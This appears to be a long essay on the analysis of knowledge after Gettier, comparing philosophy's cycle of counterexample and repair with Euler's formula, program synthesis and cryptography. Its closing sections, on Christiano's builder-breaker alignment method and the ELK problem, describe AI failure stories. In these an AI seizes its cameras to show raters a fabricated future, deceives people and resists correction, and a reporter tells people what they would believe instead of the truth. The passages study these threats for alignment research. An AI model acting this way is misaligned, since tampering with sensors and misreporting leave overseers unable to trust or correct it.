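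Many philosophers find the result hard to accept. The demon's victim reasons as carefully as anyone else, and it seems harsh to say that their beliefs are less justified. Williamson usually answers that the victim has a good excuse for those beliefs, which is not the same as being justified.

The book also proposes that one should assert p only if one knows p. This rule explains why Lottie, who believes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost, shouldn't flatly tell someone "It lost". It also explains why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any statement, and why it would be strange to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is", although this could well be true. Critics reply that a person with excellent but misleading evidence does nothing wrong by saying what the evidence supports. Williamson can say that such a person broke the rule but had good reason to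 think they were keeping it. Philosophers still disagree about whether his rule is better than one that requires only good evidence.

Finally, Williamson reverses the usual order of explanation and explains belief in terms of knowledge. To believe p is, roughly, to treat p as if one knew it, mainly by relying on it when deciding what to do. Mere belief is then "a kind of botched knowing". This handles Radford's nervous examinee rather well. Someone who thinks he is guessing will hardly rely on his answer, so it is unclear whether he believes it and, for the same reason, whether he knows it.

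### Is this an analysis after all?

Williamson's description can be written as a biconditional: S knows that p if and only if S is in some factive mental state towards p. He also proves that any verb that obeys his principles for "know" applies in exactly the same cases as "know". Suppose that a new verb, "schnow", obeys the same two rules: it expresses a factive mental state, and anyone in any factive mental state towards p schnows p. Knowing is a factive mental state, so whoever knows p schnows p. Schnowing is also one, so by the rules for "know", whoever schnows p knows p.

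He says this is not an analysis, because it does not break the concept into simpler parts. Logicians can characterize identity in the same way, using the rules that everything is identical to itself and that whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical to it. But a child who thinks that Istanbul is Constantinople is not thinking about those rules.

The reply is reasonable, but "believes truly" is factive too. If it expressed a mental state of the relevant kind, every true belief would be knowledge. Williamson excludes it partly because it can be analyzed into "believes" and "true", and his rules cover only expressions that have no analysis. So anyone who applies the description to "know" has already assumed that "know" has no analysis. The description may explain why people care about knowledge, but it can't be evidence that the search for a definition was hopeless.

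### What the programme says about Gettier cases

On Williamson's account, Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because he is in no factive mental state towards that proposition. He doesn't see or remember that it is so. But Williamson relied on a verdict about knowledge to decide whether the person who fears a hallucination is in such a state. He argued that they don't see that it is raining *because* they don't know what they are looking at. So the account doesn't help anyone who is undecided about Henry and his barn. People who think Henry knows will say that he sees that there is a barn in front of him, and people who think he doesn't know will deny it.

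Williamson has two partial replies. He accepts that knowledge has informative necessary conditions, including safety, and Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona is not safe. But he also holds that in hard cases we may have to decide whether a person knows something before we can decide whether their belief is safe. If safety is understood this way, we can use it to describe the hard cases but not to decide them.

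In 2013 he also derived cases of justified true belief without knowledge from a formal model that takes knowledge as basic. It compares the real value of some quantity, e, with its apparent value, f. A person who goes by appearances knows only that the real value lies within

|e − f| + c

of the apparent one, where c is a margin for error that remains even when appearances are perfectly accurate. Suppose that the quantity is temperature, c is 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 20. If the temperature really is 20, the person reading it knows that it is between 18 and 22. If it is actually 21, they know only that it is between 17 and 23. But for all they know, the reading is exact, and the model counts them as justified in believing what they would know if it were. They therefore have a justified belief that the temperature is between 18 and 22. This is true, and they don't know it.

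This is a partial explanation, since it shows how someone can have a justified true belief without knowledge when appearances are only slightly off. However, the result depends on assuming that people know less when their instruments are less accurate, which a defender of JTB need not grant. The person with the thermometer is also not much like Smith, because the thermometer is nearly right, while Smith was completely wrong about who would get the job and his conclusion was true only by coincidence. Nagel's worry that such simple models leave out a great deal seems apt.

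### Craig, Kornblith and Kaplan

Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) starts from the need to pick out good informants. People in a small community want true beliefs about their surroundings, and someone up a tree may be able to see whether a tiger is coming when those on the ground cannot. The people on the ground can't pick out a good informant by checking whether the answer is true, because that is what they are trying to find out. They have to rely on some detectable feature that usually goes with being right, such as having a clear view.

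A knower is not always a good informant, since a spy may know a great deal that she will never tell anyone. Craig answers that the concept of knowledge gradually became independent of the needs of one person asking one question, a process he calls "objectivisation". People recommend informants to others, who may need them in different circumstances, and it then matters less whether the informant is easy to recognise or willing to talk.

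Craig's account explains why so many analyses of knowledge looked promising. Good evidence, a reliable process and a causal link to the fact are all common marks of someone who is likely to be right. But an informant can be useful without any given one of these, so a definition that requires one will run into counterexamples. Gettier's Smith is a harder case for Craig, because anyone who asked Smith about the ten coins would get a true answer. Craig can say that nobody who knew the whole story would recommend Smith as a source. That is surely right, but such a person would not need to ask Smith. Williamson objects that Craig starts from our need for true beliefs, as though it were more basic than our need for knowledge.

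Kornblith, in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), treats knowledge as a *natural kind*, a category that exists in nature whatever people think about it. Verdicts help to collect clear samples, and science then finds out what the samples have in common, as chemists found that gold is the element with atomic number 79. The relevant science for knowledge is the study of animal minds and behaviour. A piping plover, for example, will pretend to have a broken wing to draw a predator away from its nest, which requires keeping track of the predator. The bird's beliefs and desires may explain what it does on one occasion, but Kornblith says that plovers still have the capacities they use because those capacities reliably produce true beliefs. He concludes that knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

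This is very close to the simple reliabilism that William Harper attacked with his story of the bombed Pinto. Kornblith still states conditions for knowledge, but he doesn't let verdicts about cases refute them. He can call the verdict on Harper's Smith a mistake, like the old belief that whales are fish. His difficulty is to show that biologists need *knowledge* for their explanations. If they can explain the same things by citing true beliefs and reliable capacities separately, it isn't clear that the two together form a natural kind.

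Kaplan's way of giving up the definition is the most radical. In *It's Not What You Know That Counts* (1985), he asked what difference Gettier's discovery makes to someone trying to find something out. Smith can check whether his evidence is good, and if he decides that it is, he will conclude that his belief is true. He can then check whether he is in a Gettier case only by gathering more evidence about the job and the coins, which he might have had reason to do anyway. The missing condition, whatever it is, therefore doesn't change how he should investigate.

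Jonathan Bennett had a similar attitude. Williamson recalls that at a conference in 1990, Bennett said he had never used the concept of knowledge in his philosophical work and advised Williamson to do the same. Williamson immediately thought this was Bennett's big mistake.

Kaplan's argument is convincing about a person's own present beliefs, but less so about other people's. Someone deciding whether to rely on Smith's next report about the company has reason to care that his last belief was true only by luck. Kaplan could answer that they need only notice that Smith was wrong about Jones, without asking whether he knew anything. That answer may work for Gettier's own cases, but it would be harder to apply to Henry, who has made no mistake about the barn in front of him and is still a bad guide to barns in that county.

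### What the work achieved

In *Post-Gettier Epistemology* (2019), Becker holds that philosophers learn a lot from failed analyses, because each failure forces them to think about knowledge in a new way. He raises the worry that, without an agreed definition, decades of work on counterexamples can look like a contest in knocking down other people's theories, but he thinks this worry misses the point.

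This is partly right. They learned what some conditions require us to give up, which is useful whether or not anyone finds a definition. For instance, a person who requires sensitivity has to give up closure. Other ideas began as repairs to the definition but turned out to matter for their own sake, such as reliabilism, which is now one of the main theories of justification. It doesn't follow that the method was efficient, since Zagzebski's general argument came 31 years after Gettier's paper.

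In *The rise and fall of counterexamples*, Gutting (2009) follows the debate from Gettier through Goldman's 1979 paper on justified belief to David Lewis's "Elusive Knowledge" (1996). He finds that Lewis's paper uses more complex forms of argument than the bare counterexample. The chapter is from Gutting's book *What Philosophers Know*, which argues that philosophers have a substantial body of knowledge even though they have not settled the big questions.

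Lewis's paper is a good example of the later work. He proposed that S knows that p if and only if S's evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, apart from those that we are properly ignoring. Most of the paper is about which possibilities we may ignore. One rule is that we may not ignore a possibility that closely resembles the actual situation in some salient way. In the story of Nogot and Havit, one possibility is that Nogot is just as he actually is, driving a Ford he doesn't own, and Havit has no car. Smith's evidence doesn't eliminate this possibility, and it is too much like the truth about Nogot to ignore, so Smith doesn't know that someone in his office owns a Ford.

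The "we" in Lewis's definition refers to the people talking about S. If they start discussing demons, they are no longer ignoring demons, and they can no longer truly say that S "knows" he has hands. This is a version of *contextualism*, on which the standard for "know" shifts with the conversation. It explains why scepticism seems convincing in a seminar and absurd outside it. But the definition has a familiar weakness, because it depends heavily on the word "properly", which Lewis needed a list of rules to explain.

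### What philosophers think now

The best figures on current opinion come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which invited 7,685 philosophers around the world to take part. As Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. One question asked about the analysis of knowledge, and these are the numbers who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

| Answer | Philosophers | Share |
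|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | 242 | 23.6% |
| Another analysis | 330 | 32.2% |
| No analysis | 314 | 30.6% |
| Other | 142 | 13.9% |

The percentages are of the 1,025 people who answered, and they add up to slightly more than 100% because a few chose more than one answer. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* also give figures that exclude these few. In those figures, about 55% thought that knowledge has some kind of analysis and 30% thought that it has none. So after twenty years, the central negative claim of the knowledge-first programme was popular but still a minority view.

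Nearly a quarter of the philosophers chose the definition that most textbooks say Gettier refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports almost universal agreement among epistemologists that JTB has counterexamples, but the survey was open to all philosophers, and only 407 of the 1,785 listed epistemology among their specialities. Some who chose JTB may have meant that it is a good approximation, or that Smith's belief isn't really justified, though the survey didn't collect reasons.

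It also has the usual problems of a voluntary survey. Fewer than one in four of the people invited completed it. Only a sixth of them had to answer this question, and most of the others who saw it had chosen to answer extra questions. The answers are now six years old, and they can't show a trend because the first survey, in 2009, did not include the question.

Opinion did shift on a related question. In 2020, 54.6% favoured contextualism about claims to know, and 25.5% favoured *invariantism*, the view that the standard stays fixed. Among comparable departments, the shift away from invariantism since 2009 was the largest change on any question the survey asked both times. Most philosophers also still supported conceptual analysis. When asked which methods were the most useful or important, 70.9% endorsed it and 11.6% rejected it, although only about half endorsed philosophy based on intuitions.

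## When cycles of counterexample and repair come to an end

Philosophers have been amending definitions of knowledge since 1963 and still disagree about whether a correct one exists. People in some other fields have gone through a similar cycle of general proposal, counterexample and revision, and have reached a point where they could stop. Mathematicians did so with a formula about solid shapes, computer scientists turned the cycle into an algorithm, and cryptographers went through it while working out what it means to keep a message secret.

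### Euler's formula

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and straight edges. If V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Pyramids and prisms also give 2, and Euler conjectured that every polyhedron does. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, reconstructs mathematicians' later arguments about the formula as a conversation in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes.

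The teacher begins with a proof that comes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. F has gone down by 1, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals across the faces until they are all triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
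3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working inwards from the boundary in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, and the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A year or two after Cauchy presented this proof, Simon Lhuilier published counterexamples to the conjecture. One was a cube with a cubic hollow inside it, which has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube and gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lhuilier got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where he had noticed crystals enclosed in other, translucent crystals. Another counterexample was a picture frame. If its four bars meet at slanted joints, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

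One pupil wants to give up the conjecture. Another, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is not a polyhedron. A polyhedron is a surface, he says, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. When a classmate joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. To exclude the picture frame, he adds a clause about how planes cut through the solid. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*, and his footnotes show that real mathematicians proposed these definitions. A pupil suggests sarcastically that Delta should define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which is the geometrical equivalent of defining knowledge as "justified true belief that is not a Gettier case". One nineteenth-century mathematician had seriously suggested this definition of a polyhedron.

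*Exception-barring* means accepting the counterexamples and restricting the claim. Beta first says that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, then adds an exception for the joined tetrahedra. But he can't know that his list is complete. A small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's top face is not on it, and gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Beta also tries limiting the claim to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. The formula holds for these, but also for many dented ones, and restricting the claim this way doesn't explain what convexity has to do with it.

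The teacher's own method, *lemma incorporation*, is to find the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and make it a condition of the theorem. For the picture frame, this is the first step, because one cannot stretch the frame flat after removing a face. For the small cube on top of the large one, it is the second step, because the face around the base of the small cube is a ring. A line drawn from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge adds 1 to E but doesn't cut the face in two, so F stays the same. The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron that one can stretch flat after removing a face and whose faces have no holes.

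This resembles adding clauses to JTB, except that each clause must come from the proof. One pupil's counterexample is a cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, and so gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. He thinks any condition that excludes the cylinder would be an adequate repair. Another pupil objects that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then do. The proof supplies the right condition, which is that drawing diagonals must divide every face into triangles. This is impossible on a circle with no vertices. Lehrer and Paxson had no proof to examine when they met the case of the professor's birthplace. Many clauses would have excluded it, and they could choose between them only by trying them on more cases.

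Lemma incorporation also led to new mathematics, because once people knew why the proof failed for the picture frame, they could extend it. Saw through the frame along one of its slanted joints. This doubles the four edges and four vertices at the joint and adds two new faces, so V − E + F goes up by 2. The result is a bent bar, which the improved theorem covers, so its total is 2 and the frame's must have been 0. If a solid needs h such cuts before one can stretch it flat, the same reasoning gives

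V − E + F = 2 − 2h.

The frame is now an example of a more general theorem. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) includes this step in its outline of Lakatos's method, in which counterexamples become new examples and open up new fields of inquiry.

The word "polyhedron" is eventually dropped. Cauchy's proof works equally well for a globe with countries drawn on it, as long as no country forms a ring, as Italy does around San Marino. Topology, the study of properties that survive stretching, grew out of such proofs. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that the formula did pick out a class worth distinguishing, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere, but doubts that Lakatos's method brings such changes about. Monster-barring was also of some use, since Delta's claim that a polyhedron is a surface later became standard, though only because Cauchy's proof is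 about surfaces.

In the dialogue, the cycle never quite ends. One pupil fears a "vicious infinity" of ever longer theorems. The class sceptic argues that one can refute any statement by using one of its words more broadly. He does this with "stretching" by splitting an edge in two and calling that a stretch. The reply is that stretching is a one-to-one mapping that is continuous in both directions, which excludes splitting. The sceptic calls this more monster-barring, and he has a point, but mathematicians now accept definitions of that kind as fixing what the theorem is about. Anyone may go on to study a wider class of objects, but that raises a new question and does not refute the old theorem.

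### The cycle as an algorithm

Many problems in computing have the form "find an x such that, for every y, condition P holds", or

∃x ∀y P(x, y).

The search for an analysis of knowledge has roughly this form too, with x a definition and y a possible case that it has to classify correctly. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, is a standard method for solving such problems:

1. Propose an x that works for every y on a list. (The list is empty at first.) If there is no such x, stop, because the problem has no solution.
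2. Search for a y that breaks x.
3. If there is no such y, stop, because x is a solution.
4. Otherwise, add y to the list and go back to step 1.

According to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), programmers first used CEGIS to complete "sketches", programs with parts left blank. A second program, the reference, shows what the finished one should compute. Suppose the reference takes a whole number y, adds it to itself and adds 3. The sketch is "multiply y by a, then add b", where a and b are each a whole number from 0 to 9, so there are 100 candidates.

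- The computer proposes a = 0 and b = 0. This fails when y = 0, because it gives 0 and the right answer is 3. Only the ten candidates with b = 3 give the right answer for that input.
- It proposes a = 0 and b = 3. This fails when y = 1, because it gives 3 and the right answer is 5. Only a = 2 and b = 3 is right for both inputs.
- It proposes a = 2 and b = 3. No y breaks this, so the search is over.

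Now suppose the reference program squares y, while the sketch stays the same. For the sketch to be right when y is 0, b must be 0. For it to be right when y is 1 as well, a must be 1. But with these values the sketch gives 2 when y is 2, and the right answer is 4. No candidate is left, so the computer stops and reports that the sketch has no solution. These three inputs rule out every possible a and b, not only those up to 9.

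The search must end if there are finitely many candidates. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that, when variables are either true or false, every round eliminates at least one candidate, and no counterexample already found can break a later one. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) notes that with infinitely many candidates, the search may or may not end.

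It is easy to construct a cycle that never ends. Suppose a program must always return the same whole number c, and c must be at least as large as every whole number y. The computer proposes 0 and gets the counterexample 1, proposes 1 and gets 2, and so on for ever. Each candidate handles every counterexample found so far, but infinitely many values of y still break it.

Choosing counterexamples more carefully may not help. *Are There Good Mistakes?* proves that always using the smallest one does not let CEGIS solve any additional problems. Making each counterexample eliminate more candidates does help. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) deals with candidates described by real numbers, where the search can also run forever. It makes the condition slightly stricter, so that a counterexample to one candidate also eliminates everything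 within a fixed distance of that candidate. Later candidates must then lie at least that far away, and a bounded region can hold only finitely many points that far apart. The stricter condition may exclude real solutions, so if the search finds nothing, one can halve the extra margin and start again.

All this assumes that the computer can determine when no counterexamples remain. In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020), the check proves a candidate correct for all inputs by showing that "some y breaks this candidate" cannot be true. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* points out that CEGIS can also run with a checker that finds counterexamples but cannot certify that there are none. If such a checker finds nothing, the candidate may be correct, or the checker may have missed a counterexample. Philosophers who have run out of objections to a definition likewise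 cannot tell whether it is correct or whether they have missed a counterexample.

### Secrets and attackers

Cryptographers began with a looser version of the cycle, telling stories about how someone might learn a secret. Suppose a company sends orders to its broker using public-key encryption, so that anyone can encrypt a message to the broker but only the broker can decrypt it. The method always encrypts the same message in the same way. An eavesdropper who suspects that today's order is either "buy" or "sell" can find out which without decrypting anything, by encrypting both words herself and seeing which result matches the one the company sent.

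The story shows that being hard to decrypt isn't enough. Adding randomness repairs the problem by making the same word look different each time it is encrypted. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali went further and stated what encryption should achieve. A method has *semantic security* if seeing the encrypted form of a message gives an attacker with realistic computing power almost no help in working out anything about the message.

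An equivalent definition describes a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, someone encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and she has to guess which. The method is secure if no efficient way of playing gives her a noticeably better than ½ chance of guessing right. A counterexample is an efficient way of playing that gives her such a chance, and anyone can test it by playing many rounds. The eavesdropper's trick wins every round against any public-key method without randomness, so none of those methods is secure. For their own method, Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could win noticeably more than half the time could also solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians believe to be intractable.

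That proof depends on an unproved assumption about number theory, and it covers only the kind of attacker in the definition, who can encrypt messages and eavesdrop. Some real attackers can also send altered messages to the recipient and watch what happens. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that if a web server revealed only whether a decrypted message had the right format, an attacker could recover someone else's message by sending the server about a million altered messages.

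Cryptographers had by then worked out a stronger definition, in which the attacker may ask for the decryption of any text except the one she is trying to read. Goldwasser and Micali's method doesn't meet this definition, because the attacker can change the encrypted text without changing the message inside and ask for the decryption of the changed version. Other attackers measured how long a computer takes to decrypt, which the stronger definition doesn't cover either.

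So cryptographers have ended one cycle of counterexample and repair but not another. They can often settle by proof whether a method meets a given definition, at least given assumptions like the one about number theory. But whether the definition allows for everything an attacker can do depends on the world, and they still find out by thinking up stories or by suffering an attack. An attack that the definition left out does not refute the earlier proof, which remains correct about the weaker attacker.

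Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who tests proposals by looking for stories about how they could fail, appeals to this precedent in *My research methodology* (2021). He says that modern cryptography began with stories about how someone learns something about your secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. His other example is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define either. He adds that cryptographers sometimes go back to informal stories when they need a new definition.

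Christiano also points out where the comparison is weak. Most theoretical computer scientists leave the informal stage quickly and then work with precise definitions. Their hard cases are things like graphs, which they can specify completely by listing the points and connections, whereas a story about the world always leaves something out. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree, since people rarely write out the whole graph. That seems too optimistic, because two theorists who disagree about a graph can still write it out and run the algorithm on it. People could check the eavesdropper's trick in the same way before anyone had defined semantic security. The precedent shows that informal stories can lead to a definition, but we can't tell how often they do from one successful field.

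### What the closed cycles had in common

The table below compares the three fields with the analysis of knowledge. The list of conditions is original to this report. It rests on three cases chosen because their cycles of counterexample and repair ended, at least in part, so it can suggest which conditions matter but not prove it.

| Condition | Euler's formula | Program synthesis | Cryptography | Analysis of knowledge |
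|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed test for a counterexample | Yes, once the terms are fixed | Yes | Yes, once the definition is fixed | Only in some cases |
| A limited space of candidates | Partly, since conditions must come from the proof | Often | No | No |
| Counterexamples that eliminate whole classes | Yes | Often | Yes | Rarely |
| A possible proof that no solution exists | Yes | Yes, if no candidate is left | Yes, for some goals | Only for some kinds of analysis |

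An agreed test is the only condition that all three fields clearly meet, and mathematicians and cryptographers had to create theirs. They replaced an everyday idea, such as a solid or a secret, with a defined one. Few people objected, because mathematicians wanted a theorem and cryptographers wanted safe messages, and neither goal required capturing what the original word meant. A philosopher can replace "knows" with a defined term too, but anyone who wanted to understand knowledge will ask whether the new term still applies to the same cases. To answer, the philosopher has to return to verdicts about people like Henry. Cryptographers have a more independent check on their definitions, because an attacker who reads the message shows that something was wrong.

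A limited space of candidates guarantees that CEGIS will stop, though cryptographers managed without one. Epistemologists can always add another clause to a definition, as Chisholm did. They could make the search finite by limiting a definition's length, since there are only finitely many English sentences of fifty words or fewer. In practice this would not help much, because they could still adjust the meaning of a loose term such as "nearby" to suit each new case.

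The fields also differ in how much a counterexample eliminates. In the example with 100 candidates, the input 0 removed 90 of them. Most of the numbered cases in Shope's survey were aimed at one definition or a few similar ones, and a small amendment to the definition was often enough to avoid the counterexample. Zagzebski's recipe is the main exception, since it refutes many analyses at once.

A proof that no solution exists can end a search as decisively as finding one. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that a method of encryption that reveals nothing about the message, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, the attacker could decrypt a text with every key and rule out any message that didn't appear among the results. Cryptographers who wanted short keys therefore stopped looking for perfect secrecy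 and asked what an attacker with limited computing power could do.

Euler's formula gives another such proof. Suppose that every face of a solid has p sides and q faces meet at every vertex. Each edge belongs to two faces and joins two vertices, so F = 2E/p and V = 2E/q. Putting these into V − E + F = 2 and dividing by 2E gives

1/p + 1/q = 1/2 + 1/E.

The left side must therefore be more than ½. Since p and q are at least 3, one of them must be 3 and the other 3, 4 or 5. That leaves five combinations, one each for the tetrahedron, cube, octahedron, dodecahedron and icosahedron, so nobody needs to look for a sixth regular solid of this kind.

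Floridi hoped for a result like these when he compared repairing JTB to squaring the circle. Mathematicians could prove that squaring the circle is impossible because the problem allows only a straightedge and compass, and they could describe exactly which lengths those tools can construct. Philosophers have never agreed on which terms a definition of knowledge may use, beyond excluding "knowledge" itself and any term that implicitly relies on it. Until they do, the claim that no definition exists is not precise enough to prove.

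## How the builder-breaker method works in AI alignment

Paul Christiano uses imaginary AI systems to test training methods, much as epistemologists use imaginary people to test definitions of knowledge. In *My research methodology*, he describes his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible training method and a plausible story about how it fails. If the story holds up, he changes the method or looks for another one.

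He wants to rule out *egregious misalignment*, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A *failure story* is a plausible account of how a proposed method leads to such an AI. A method also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning that it needs so much more computing power, or performs so much worse, that developers would be tempted to use an unsafe method instead. Without this condition, a method could always succeed by producing an AI too weak to do any harm.

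### Why one story is enough

Most proposals for making AI safe depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, such as what very large networks will learn and how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out. He therefore judges each method by the worst plausible case, so a single plausible story in which it fails can rule it out, even if that story is unlikely.

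This is close to the standard for an analysis of knowledge, which has to hold in every possible case. Christiano's standard is slightly weaker, since his methods need to work only in every *plausible* case, but he sets a low bar for plausibility. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how he decides that a story is good enough, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He also sees no need to draw a firm line, because the best remaining story should become harder to believe as methods improve, until it is obviously implausible.

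He gives practical reasons for working this way. It is usually quicker to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Since the method has to work even in simple, extreme cases, he can spend his time on those. He can also work on systems that nobody can build yet.

### From human feedback to imitative generalisation

Christiano's first example is training with human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show if it takes various actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI then searches for plans that lead to highly rated videos.

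In the failure story, the AI's predictions come to draw on more about the world than the people rating the videos understand. Some plans involve taking control of the cameras in ways that nobody watching could notice, then feeding them a convincing fiction. The fiction can look better than any real future, so the search picks one of those plans. In 2021 Christiano thought this would probably happen eventually but was far from certain. He could find nothing in the story that contradicted what he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to look for another method.

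*Iterated amplification* gives the human raters AI assistants, which can point out consequences that the raters missed. Researchers train the assistants on tasks that they can divide into parts small enough for a person to check. But a model may learn to predict the videos by searching a vast number of possible theories of the world, and there may be no way to divide that search into parts for the assistants. The resulting theory also covers events off camera, such as what code a distant computer is running. If the raters refuse to use this theory, they lose out to competitors who do, but if they use it without being able to question it, they can't tell when a plan involves hacking the cameras.

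Christiano's next proposal, *imitative generalisation*, replaces that search with a search for a theory that people can understand. The chosen theory should be plausible to a person and also let that person predict the videos well. Someone who understood it could then work out whether a plan involved hacking the cameras. In simplified form, the search looks for the theory with the highest value of

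log P(theory) + log P(videos | theory),

where the first term measures how plausible the theory is in advance and the second how well it predicts.

Suppose the best theory describes the world atom by atom, and there is an easy way to read the video data directly off the atoms. Explaining which atoms make up a person or a camera would add claims to the theory. Those claims would make the theory less probable in advance, which lowers the first term. They wouldn't improve its predictions, so the second term would stay the same. The search therefore leaves those claims out, and people end up with an excellent theory that doesn't identify the things they care about.

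This story is impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate every one of its own atoms. Christiano then repaired the story, much as Feldman rewrote the case of Nogot's Ford to remove the false lemma. The same problem returns even if the theory doesn't go down to atoms, as long as it uses concepts that are lower-level than human ones or alien to them. So in this method, people amend the counterexamples as well as the proposals.

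### Two ways to succeed

When Christiano can't think of a failure story for a general approach, he describes the approach in more detail, which usually makes one easier to find. The best outcome would be a fully specified method with no known failure story. He would then want people to build it and see how it works. At most, he hopes for a persuasive case for the method, backed by several years of unsuccessful searches for a failure story, rather than a proof of safety.

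If every method seems to fail and he has no new ideas, he goes back to the stories and looks for hidden contradictions. He may also add an assumption about the world that rules out some of the stories. Failing that, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as another kind of success. Such an account would correspond to Zagzebski's recipe, which showed why a large class of definitions had to fail.

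In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He based this mostly on optimistic intuitions, including that many problems in theoretical computer science turn out to have either a solution or a clear reason why none exists. One of his biggest concerns about the method was whether the task is possible at all, and he admitted that its terms, such as "plausible story", were very imprecise. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter.

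### The diamond and the reporter

Later that year the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded, applied the method to one problem in detail. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates its many locks and devices. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions with the best predicted result.

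A sequence of actions too complicated for anyone to follow might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, although nothing in the video reveals it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the AI to report such facts.

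The obvious approach is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers only in easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and they have to hope that the reporter will also be honest in hard ones. But two very different reporters would give the right answers in the easy cases:

- The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts what it finds into human terms.
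- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases. When the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator does not, so the human simulator fits the data better. The curve that passed through every reading of the water tank, including the wrong one, had the same problem.

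To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with *Bayes nets*, networks in which arrows link each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location. The direct translator would go through the points until it found the diamond. Real neural networks are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train.

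### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. Each round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor and the humans reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
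5. The builder can ask for more detail, or argue that the case is implausible.

If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal. The players usually leave many details vague, but either can demand more precision, as a mathematician can ask for the missing steps of an informal proof.

To win, the breaker has to show that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong even though the AI understands the question and knows enough to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows", and they say that until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". But they list some signs of knowledge. For example, some feature of the AI's calculations should vary reliably with the fact in question, and that link should be part of the reason the AI predicts well.

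Goldman and Nozick proposed conditions much like these, but Christiano and colleagues don't offer their list as an analysis of knowledge. They say that the signs are not necessary for knowledge, and that a case might show all of them even though the AI didn't really know. They use only clear cases, so they don't have to settle doubtful ones. The AI that predicts a picture of a diamond *because* a thief will put one there is meant to be a clear case. They would count it as significant progress if a proposal left only cases in which people could reasonably disagree about what the AI knew.

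### Better data and better penalties

In one proposal, the builder has a person operate the SmartVault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what really happened and can supply the right answer even when observers get it wrong. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. In training, a reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer, while the direct translator will give the right one.

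The breaker answers with a better human simulator, one that reasons like a person who has systematically checked for all hundred flaws. This simulator matches the operator's answers throughout training but fails later, when the AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

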